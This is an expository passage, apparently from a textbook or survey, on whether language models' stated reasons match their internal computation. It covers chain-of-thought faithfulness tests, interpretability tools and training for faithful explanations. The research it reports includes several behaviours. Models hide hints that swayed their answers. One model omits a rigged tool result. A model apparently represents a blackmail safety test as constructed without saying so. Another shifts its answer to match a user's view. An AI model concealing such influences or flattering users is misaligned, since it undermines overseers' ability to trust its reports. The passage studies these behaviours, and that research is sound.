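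The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. These models are now several generations old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was very low partly because the model sometimes declined to answer. With a small reasoning budget, it declined at least once in ten runs on 27.1% of the questions. With the largest budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model made up reasons for answering yes or no.

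A change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and then its reasoning could be faithful both times. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, so this explanation is hard to rule out for those pairs. But in about 18% the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's activations partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began. They estimate that around 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so in the models with the lowest rates of unfaithfulness, some of the unfaithful pairs may be due to faulty questions.

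Researchers have run both kinds of test on DeepSeek R1. In Young's study, hints changed its answer about 41% of the time, and the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of those cases, or roughly one hinted question in ten. In the paired test, fewer than one pair in 250 was unfaithful. The two tests measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that planted hints exaggerate how often a hidden influence decides an ordinary answer.

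However, the paired test finds only influences that lead to contradictions. A model that always judged the more famous place to be bigger would answer both questions consistently and pass, even if its reasoning never mentioned fame. A low rate of contradictions on paired questions therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is nearly always complete.

### When an unmentioned hint shapes the steps

Suppose someone adds a note to the kettle customer's record: "A colleague thinks this refund should go through." The chatbot now writes, "The kettle arrived on 14 May, which is 28 days ago. The limit is 30 days, so the refund is allowed." The note changed the decision but doesn't appear in the reasoning, so the hint test would classify the reasoning as unfaithful. But the model may have reached its decision through the steps it wrote, with the note affecting only which date it counted from.

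Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. With two larger models, the highest figure was 72%. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped to produce the original answer despite omitting the hint.

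They also separated the hint's effects by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs. For the refund, the calculation would be

direct effect = P(refund | note, old reasoning) − P(refund | no note, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(refund | no note, new reasoning) − P(refund | no note, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the chatbot wrote without the note, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the note. Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.10 with the old reasoning and no note, 0.25 with the old reasoning and the note, and 0.70 with the new reasoning and no note. The direct effect of the note is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.60, so the note acts mainly through the reasoning.

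Zaman and Srivastava found that hints attributed to a professor had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was an answer given in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. The reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote with this hint even made the hinted answer less likely.

Their other argument, based on repeated sampling, is weaker. They reason that if a model omits a hint for lack of space, some of its attempts should mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two small models. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts would also have a chance of about 0.89 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A support agent who reads one attempt from such a model would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

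The model that checked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Judged against the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the dots experiment on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Zaman and Srivastava still consider the hint test useful for measuring whether a known influence appears in a model's reasoning. In the refund case, an auditor would want to know that a colleague's opinion changed the starting date, but the reasoning omits this.

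### Cutting short and altering the reasoning

Replacing reasoning with dots is one of several tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. In another, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The original reasoning correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model reached 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

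The table shows four of the researchers' eight tasks. The middle columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Task | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
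| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The assistant could answer the easy science questions without reasoning, so altering the reasoning had little effect on its answers. On the logic questions, the reasoning often affected the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model uses its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning for most tasks, probably because they could do more without it.

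Results for newer models differ widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which covers 16 frontier models, reports that removing any single step changed the answer to fewer than 2% of 486 medical questions. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports that editing a step, rather than removing it, changed the answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. That study used small Qwen3 models and questions that require combining several facts.

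The models and tasks differ, and so do the edits to the reasoning. A model can fill in a missing step from memory or from another sentence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes its failed removal tests to this redundancy. A false statement is harder to work around than a missing one, so changing "30 days" to "14 days" in the returns policy can show that the answer depends on the policy even when removing the policy does not.

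Edits can mislead in the other direction. If the engineer changes 40 days to 20 but leaves "so the request is late" in place, the chatbot may refuse the refund only because of that clause. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading finished reasoning mostly follow any answer stated in it, even if they needed the earlier steps to reach that answer. The engineer should therefore delete everything after the altered number and let the chatbot continue from there.

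The effect of an edit also depends on where in the reasoning it falls. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point at which a model would already give its final answer if made to answer immediately. The researchers then changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning by small amounts. With gpt-oss-20b, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before this point and in 95% when they came after it.

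A model can keep writing long after it could first give its final answer. In the five models examined in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. These figures may overstate how early the models settled, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it later.

### Misreading which step mattered

Readers can't easily tell which sentences of a model's reasoning affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes steps in a geometry solution where the model checks its own work. These steps look equally important but can differ in how much they improve the chance of a correct answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, expressions of doubt were common even after the answer was effectively fixed, so "wait, let me check" is weak evidence that the answer could still have changed.

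Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can identify which earlier sentence a later one depends on in a model's reasoning, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple school mathematics, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the missing one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each of which required picking the one sentence out of four whose removal had this effect.

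Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor experience with AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on DeepSeek R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

One question concerns a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what to find first. Removing the obvious choice, the earlier sentence that contains the number 60, made no difference, presumably because the number was also in the original problem.

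In this example, the remark changed what the model wrote next, but the model might have reached the same total without it. Participants may have looked for the source of a fact when the correct answer was a sentence that set the direction of the text. The results are good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to another, but they don't measure how well people can tell which steps determined the final answer.

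Larkfield's support agents may not see the reasoning, because commercial chatbots usually show users only a summary of it or only the answer. No study here measures what the summaries leave out, but Young compared full reasoning with final answers. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the answer format could also explain it, since the prompt asked the models only to select an option.

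The full reasoning may mention the colleague's note even if the summary doesn't. Larkfield's engineer can still detect the note's influence by comparing decisions made with and without it. She can also ask the model both whether the request is inside the return period and whether it is outside. To cut or alter the reasoning, she would need a model that shows all of it and accepts an edited version as input.

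## Comparing a model's reasons with its internal computation

Editing a model's written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on that text, but an engineer needs the model's activations to see what it computes between one token and the next. Larkfield has the activations for its classifier and translator but not for its rented chatbot. Most of the evidence below comes from small open models or from Anthropic researchers, who can inspect their company's models.

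### A direction for sentiment

The simplest internal feature is a direction, which is a list of numbers with as many entries as an activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the feature's score. Suppose the activation at one word of a message is (2, −1, 3) and the direction for positive sentiment is (0.6, 0, −0.8). The score is 1.2 + 0 − 2.4 = −1.2, which marks the word as negative. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries.

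In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such a direction in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled a film review template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and subtracted the average activation at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones. Four other methods gave similar directions. The direction also tracked negation. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the score for "doubt" along this direction was negative in the first layers of GPT-2 and usually positive by the tenth.

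### Reading a feature and changing it

A feature can be easy to read from the activations and still have no effect on the output. Larkfield's classifier might carry information about which product a message mentions and never use it for the label. To test whether a feature affects the output, the engineer removes it and runs the rest of the model. In the example above, she subtracts −1.2 times the direction from the activation and gets (2.72, −1, 2.04), whose sentiment score is zero. If the label and its probability stay the same, the output didn't depend on this direction at that word.

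Tigges and colleagues tested a Pythia model on reviews it had already classified correctly. When they removed the direction at every word and layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the drop was 76% of the gap between perfect accuracy and chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

Removing it only at the commas still caused an 18-point drop. The model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words at the comma and used it later. In "The kettle came quickly, but the lid does not close", the comma might hold a summary of the good news about delivery. A heatmap that highlights the comma could therefore be correct, even though it looks like a mistake.

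A direction that is good for reading sentiment can be poor for changing it. In another test, the researchers swapped the sentiment score between pairs of real reviews with opposite labels. The swap reversed the model's preference in 53.5% of cases when they used a direction trained for such swaps, compared with 16.8% for a direction from a classifier trained to read sentiment and 0.6% for a random one. The best direction therefore explains much of the computation, but not all. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, partly because the direction can vary with the data used to find it.

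A model's written explanation can also fail to match the information in its activations. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a small model to explain computer code and state a claim about it. They added a training objective that made the correct claim readable from the activations at the explanation's tokens 98.6% of the time. The explanations were fluent but described unrelated algorithms, so anyone who judged them only by the activations would have wrongly accepted them.

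### Splitting activations into many features

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers search for features without choosing a concept in advance, as they must when looking for a sentiment direction. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most of the values at zero. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* attributes the longer list to the hypothesis that models store more features than an activation has entries, which would make the features overlap. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

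These labels describe when a feature is active, not what it does. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP and similar methods could find the features that matter for sentiment. They split the activations of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features and trained a separate classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from these features. They scored the features by their contribution to this classifier. Then they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

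When the classifier was a small neural network, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But the scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and didn't reliably predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain the classifier, while the effects were measured in GPT-2, a separate model that may use other features.

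The researchers also made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. In some pairs they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in others they deleted the only sentiment word. They measured how well the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. The deleted words did matter to GPT-2's output, since its preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions.

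Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. A simpler cause may also contribute. After a deletion, the missing word's features may fall to zero, their usual value, and SHAP gives little credit to features at their usual value. At Larkfield, such a method might find what made a message sound angry but miss the effect of a customer leaving out "thank you". The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task.

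### How a model added 36 and 59

A single feature shows one part of a computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for parts of the original, and graphed which features influenced which others to produce a particular output. Each graph is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the same features in the original model.

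For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used both routes at once.

The graph for 36 + 59 contained two main paths:

- Features for approximate size combined a number near 36 with a number near 60, and activated a feature for a sum near 92.
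- Features for the last digits combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got this, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features.

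The description is right that 6 and 9 matter together, but the graph contains no step that carries a 1 and then adds the tens. The graph captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out something like carrying elsewhere in the model. Still, the description leaves out half of what the researchers found, the estimate near 92. Someone who knew arithmetic but had never seen the model could have written the same description.

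An experiment on a different text shows that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

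Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose another alternative to the schoolbook method, in which the models add two numbers by rotating along the helix, much as a clock hand moves forward 5 hours from 9 to reach 2.

### Concepts shared across languages

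Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the languages shared, 20 were active in all three. Separate features represented which language to answer in.

To test this, the researchers found features for "synonym" in an English prompt and used them to replace the "opposite" features. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. The researchers had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, so the result is better evidence of what the features can do than of how they work in ordinary use. Features near the model's input and output were more specific to a language, and English acted as a kind of default.

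Larkfield's dedicated translator may work differently, but the finding suggests what the engineer could look for. If the English "charge" activates a feature for fees that is also active for the German "Gebühr", she can suppress that feature and see whether the translation changes to "Ladung".

### The limits of circuit tracing

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret.

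The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model moved information from one position rather than another. This matters even in the example about opposites, because the "opposite" features seem to affect the "large" features partly by changing where the model attends. The researchers simplify the graphs further by grouping features by hand.

Failing to find something in a graph is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model. A successful intervention on the original model's output is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate. A trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and longer to check it, so an engineer would use this method on a few important faults rather than on every complaint.

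### Turning activations into text

Labelled features and graphs are hard to read, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The model receives the activations in place of some of its input tokens. They used about a million training examples with known answers, including questions about a chatbot's instructions and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after a passage.

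To test whether the oracle could find something that wasn't in the text, they used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another set of models, which had hidden instructions, it scored 59% and the earlier method scored 52%. It was also often wrong, and because it had not been trained to express doubt, it answered just as readily when it was guessing.

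A correct answer from an oracle can still mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from the text. Suppose the engineer gives an oracle the classifier's activations for the kettle message and asks whether they represent negative sentiment. The oracle could recover "the lid does not close" and classify that sentence itself. Its "yes" would then be based on the message's wording and would not show that the classifier represented the message as negative.

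Natural-language autoencoders need no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and another to rebuild the activation, ĥ, from the description alone. They measured success as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

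where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before the tool returned anything. A graph of the features supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original question and outweighed those for the tool's result.

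### Testing the descriptions

This training rewards a description when the second model can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often made false claims about the input text, such as naming a Korean king the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They checked only claims about the text, which a reader can verify, so claims about what the model was computing could have a different error rate.

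Rebuilding the activation is a poor test of whether a description is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model compared each description with descriptions of other activations, and scored the right one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, the true version scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can contain enough to identify a conversation about a kettle and still be wrong about what the customer wanted. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a similar problem, in which the rebuilt activation depended on the wording of a false claim.

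More training doesn't clearly help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured performance on tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. Performance improved on every task early in training but later fell on some.

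The strongest check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the autoencoder's description mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might just have made the model more likely to produce that word in general.

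Another of their experiments rules this out. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. It always gave an odd number without the line and almost always an even one with it. They then replaced the reward for even numbers in the descriptions with a penalty and changed nothing else. This made odd answers more common than a random change of activation did, although the edit didn't tell the model to write an odd number. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice.

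These successes show that a particular description can be right, but the next one may still be wrong. In the CHIVE experiments, such tools did not improve predictions of how a prompt edit would change behaviour. The engineer can use the descriptions to choose what to test.

### Whether a model can report its own states

A model's activations include some information about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default, and the features for a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppress them. Changing them could make the model invent an answer. This is a simple form of self-monitoring, but it may only track whether a name is familiar. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper by other people, apparently because the name had suppressed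 these features.

A model that can use such a state may still be unable to describe it. Mayne and colleagues measured a small predictive advantage for models' own explanations, but this could come from self-knowledge or just from the explainer having the same habits as the model it explains. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing the activations. They add a direction for a concept such as "ocean" to a model's activations while the prompt mentions nothing related to it, then ask the model whether anything unusual is present. The transcript contains no clue, so a correct report must draw on the activations.

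According to Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lindsey found that language models can sometimes report that someone is steering them in this way and describe the added concept. But a user who asks a chatbot for its reasons can't tell whether this is one of the times it works. Adding "ocean" also makes a model more likely to write about the sea whatever the question is, so a fair test has to check that the model reports nothing when no concept has been added, and that its answer identifies a change instead of just mentioning the sea.

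Li and colleagues, cited by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, trained models to explain parts of their own computation, such as what a feature represents or what happens when someone replaces an activation. A model explained its own internals better than a different model explained them. This is evidence of privileged access, but only in models specially trained to answer questions about internals. It doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot uses the same access when a customer asks why it refused a refund.

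### Why stated reasons fall short

One possible reason for unfaithful explanations is that models compute in parallel, while an explanation usually gives a single line of argument. There is good evidence for the parallel computation. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work in almost every prompt they examined, and confirmed some of them by changing features. But the link to unfaithful explanations is conjecture, and a paragraph can describe two processes that happen at once. The model could have written, "I estimated about 92 and worked out that the last digit was 5."

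A model's text can also omit something that influenced its answer. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward for even numbers, although removing it from the instructions changed the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another likely case in a safety test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to "a constructed scenario". Across many transcripts, such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from removing the reward, because nobody can observe directly whether the model represented the situation as a test.

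It is less certain how much of the computation the text omits. Levy and colleagues argue that written reasoning needs to contain only what the next step requires, so most of the computation can happen within each step without being written down. They imagine a program that computes two numbers of a sequence at a time but writes down only the second. The argument shows that a text can look complete and still omit steps, but it doesn't establish how many steps language models omit or whether those steps would matter to someone asking for a reason.

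The most natural account of the addition example is Lindsey and colleagues' proposal that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process that improved its answers. The model's schoolbook reply fits this account well, but one example isn't enough to establish it, and the researchers didn't test it by changing the training data.

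In a small experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, models learned to write an explanation and a claim correctly without the claim depending strongly on the explanation. The researchers trained the models on artificial examples, each with an explanation followed by a claim. After ordinary training, the models stated the correct claim every time. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the explanation with those from another example, the claim changed to match in only 31% of cases. Adding a training objective that tied the explanation to the claim raised this to between 73% and 89%. The models were tiny and the texts artificial, so it is still an open question whether the same weak dependence explains the reasons that commercial chatbots give.

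## Training models to give more faithful explanations

Training a model to imitate people's explanations does not require its explanations to match its own computation. Developers can add this requirement by designing the model so that every prediction has to pass through the explanation, or by training an ordinary model's explanations to agree with its behaviour.

### Predicting from the selected words alone

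Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed an early model with built-in explanations in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The two parts train together, with a penalty for selections that are long or scattered.

Suppose Larkfield's engineer rebuilds the sentiment classifier this way, and the selector picks "does not close" from the kettle message. She knows without running an attribution method that the classifier can't have used "quickly", because it never received the word.

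The engineer doesn't know why the selector picked those words. It read the whole message, including "quickly", and may have classified it as a complaint before choosing any words. In an extreme case, the selector could learn to pass on a comma from every complaint and a full stop from everything else, while the classifier learned to label a comma as negative. The highlighted comma would correctly show what the classifier used, but the selector would have made the decision. To check for this, she can delete unselected words from the full message and rerun the selector and classifier. If the selection or the label changes, those words had an effect that the highlight leaves out.

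### A model built around named concepts

Madsen and colleagues apply a similar idea to a text generator, Steerling-8B, which they designed to meet their own conditions of agreement and validity. To meet the validity condition, they mask tokens throughout pretraining, so the model learns to treat a mask as missing information.

To achieve agreement, they insert a concept module just before the model computes its logits. The module splits the activation into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and a residual. Each logit splits in the same way. In an invented example, the logit for "refund" is 3.0, with 1.8 from a concept for returns policies, 0.4 from other named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Setting the returns concept to zero while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.8.

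The concepts and the residual always add up to the model's activations, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Another model's activations could be split the same way, but training pushes this model to keep the residual small and to make the named concepts match labels on the text. But the developers' measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts also counts the unnamed ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a person could interpret most of the prediction.

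Like the selector, the split shows that the returns concept raised the logit, but the layers that activated the concept are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but an auditor who trusted the name would miss the gender information.

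The design improves the validity of scores for input words more than it improves agreement between scoring methods. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the word, which is a form of leave-one-out. But they display scores from integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The two methods can give a word opposite signs, as the "not good" example showed.

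Adding a concept module seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This comparison can't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. In a better test, which compared models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computation, the module caused a small performance penalty that stayed constant with scale. The developers ran these tests themselves. They also had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. Larkfield couldn't add a concept module to its rented chatbot, so it would have to switch to a different model to get one.

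### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

The other approach keeps the ordinary design. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its written reasoning helps a reader predict what it would do on a different input. Their main setting builds on the hint test:

1. Take a question with two options and add a cue that favours one of them, such as the user's own opinion. Keep a copy without the cue.
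2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the version with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. Have the model rewrite reasoning that failed so that it openly states the cue's influence. Allow up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator.
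5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. An example's weight depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone. Repeat for up to six rounds.

The reward doesn't discourage the model from following the cue. In one example, a woman had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the user thought this was acceptable. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's view in its reasoning but justified the same answer by saying the offence was minor. After training, it called the act inconsiderate in its reasoning, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer was the same both times, but a reader of the later reasoning can predict that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

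Accuracy is a poor measure of success here. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts no influence is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore multiply the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, and take the square root. This gives a simulator that always predicts no influence a score of zero.

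Training raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts also tried prompting another model, Qwen3-235B, by asking for exhaustive reasoning, defining faithfulness and describing the test, but training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points.

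The other setting has no cues. A language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the researchers keep the pairs where the model's answer differs from the simulator's prediction. Gains here were only about 2 points, and not all of them came from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much without reading the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On a fifth dataset, of general exam questions, the simulator did not improve. This setting is closer to what a support agent needs, since customer complaints rarely include cues such as a professor's opinion.

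### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves, so explanations based on its old behaviour may no longer be true. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied whether a model then describes its old or new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if a cue were absent, and what the new answer would be. The training examples described the model's behaviour before this training.

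Suppose a hint originally changed the model's answer from B to A, but after training the model answers B with or without the hint. The training example still states that the hint matters. The trained model might repeat this, or it might correctly report that removing the hint would not change its answer.

When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals of requests. The researchers got these results only when they also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original answers. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

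Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling and suggest it depends on how often the training examples agree with the model's current behaviour. To test this, they generated new examples at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60% or below.

They also trained Qwen on explanations of the behaviour of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour more often than they matched Llama's, although the share that were right about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of the questions, so this result is hard to reconcile with a strict 70% threshold. Perhaps random errors do more harm than another model's consistent habits. Another experiment, which varied the speed of training, also gave evidence against the hypothesis.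 Guo and colleagues state in the abstract of the conference version that coupling occurs "only when" the examples stay similar enough to the model's behaviour, but the longer paper supports the weaker claim that agreement is one important factor.

To test whether the model's behaviour had just become easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, about ten points below the changed model's own score. But in the CHIVE experiments, another model trained on the same data did as well as the model it described.

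Guo and colleagues also intervened on the activations, which a test of self-knowledge requires. They copied activations between questions where removing the hint had different effects, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the answering and explaining tasks begin with the same question text, but the difference suggests that the model trained with the penalty used more of the computation behind its answer to produce its explanation.

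These explanations are very narrow. The model predicts only the effect of removing one known cue, and the researchers trained and tested each model on a single kind of task. It is unknown whether a model trained this way could give a better reason for refusing a refund.

### Improving an explanation without retraining

Larkfield can't retrain its chatbot, but it could search for better explanations. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score an explanation by contradicting it. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers no when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A language model writes the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and adds it to the question. If the answer changes to yes, the explanation scores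 highly.

The method then gives the explainer its earlier attempts with their scores and prompts it for a better explanation, repeating this until the answer flips or the attempts run out. A similar loop improves the prompt that requests explanations, using the average score over a set of examples. Chuang and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores on three datasets and closer agreement with human explanations, although that agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

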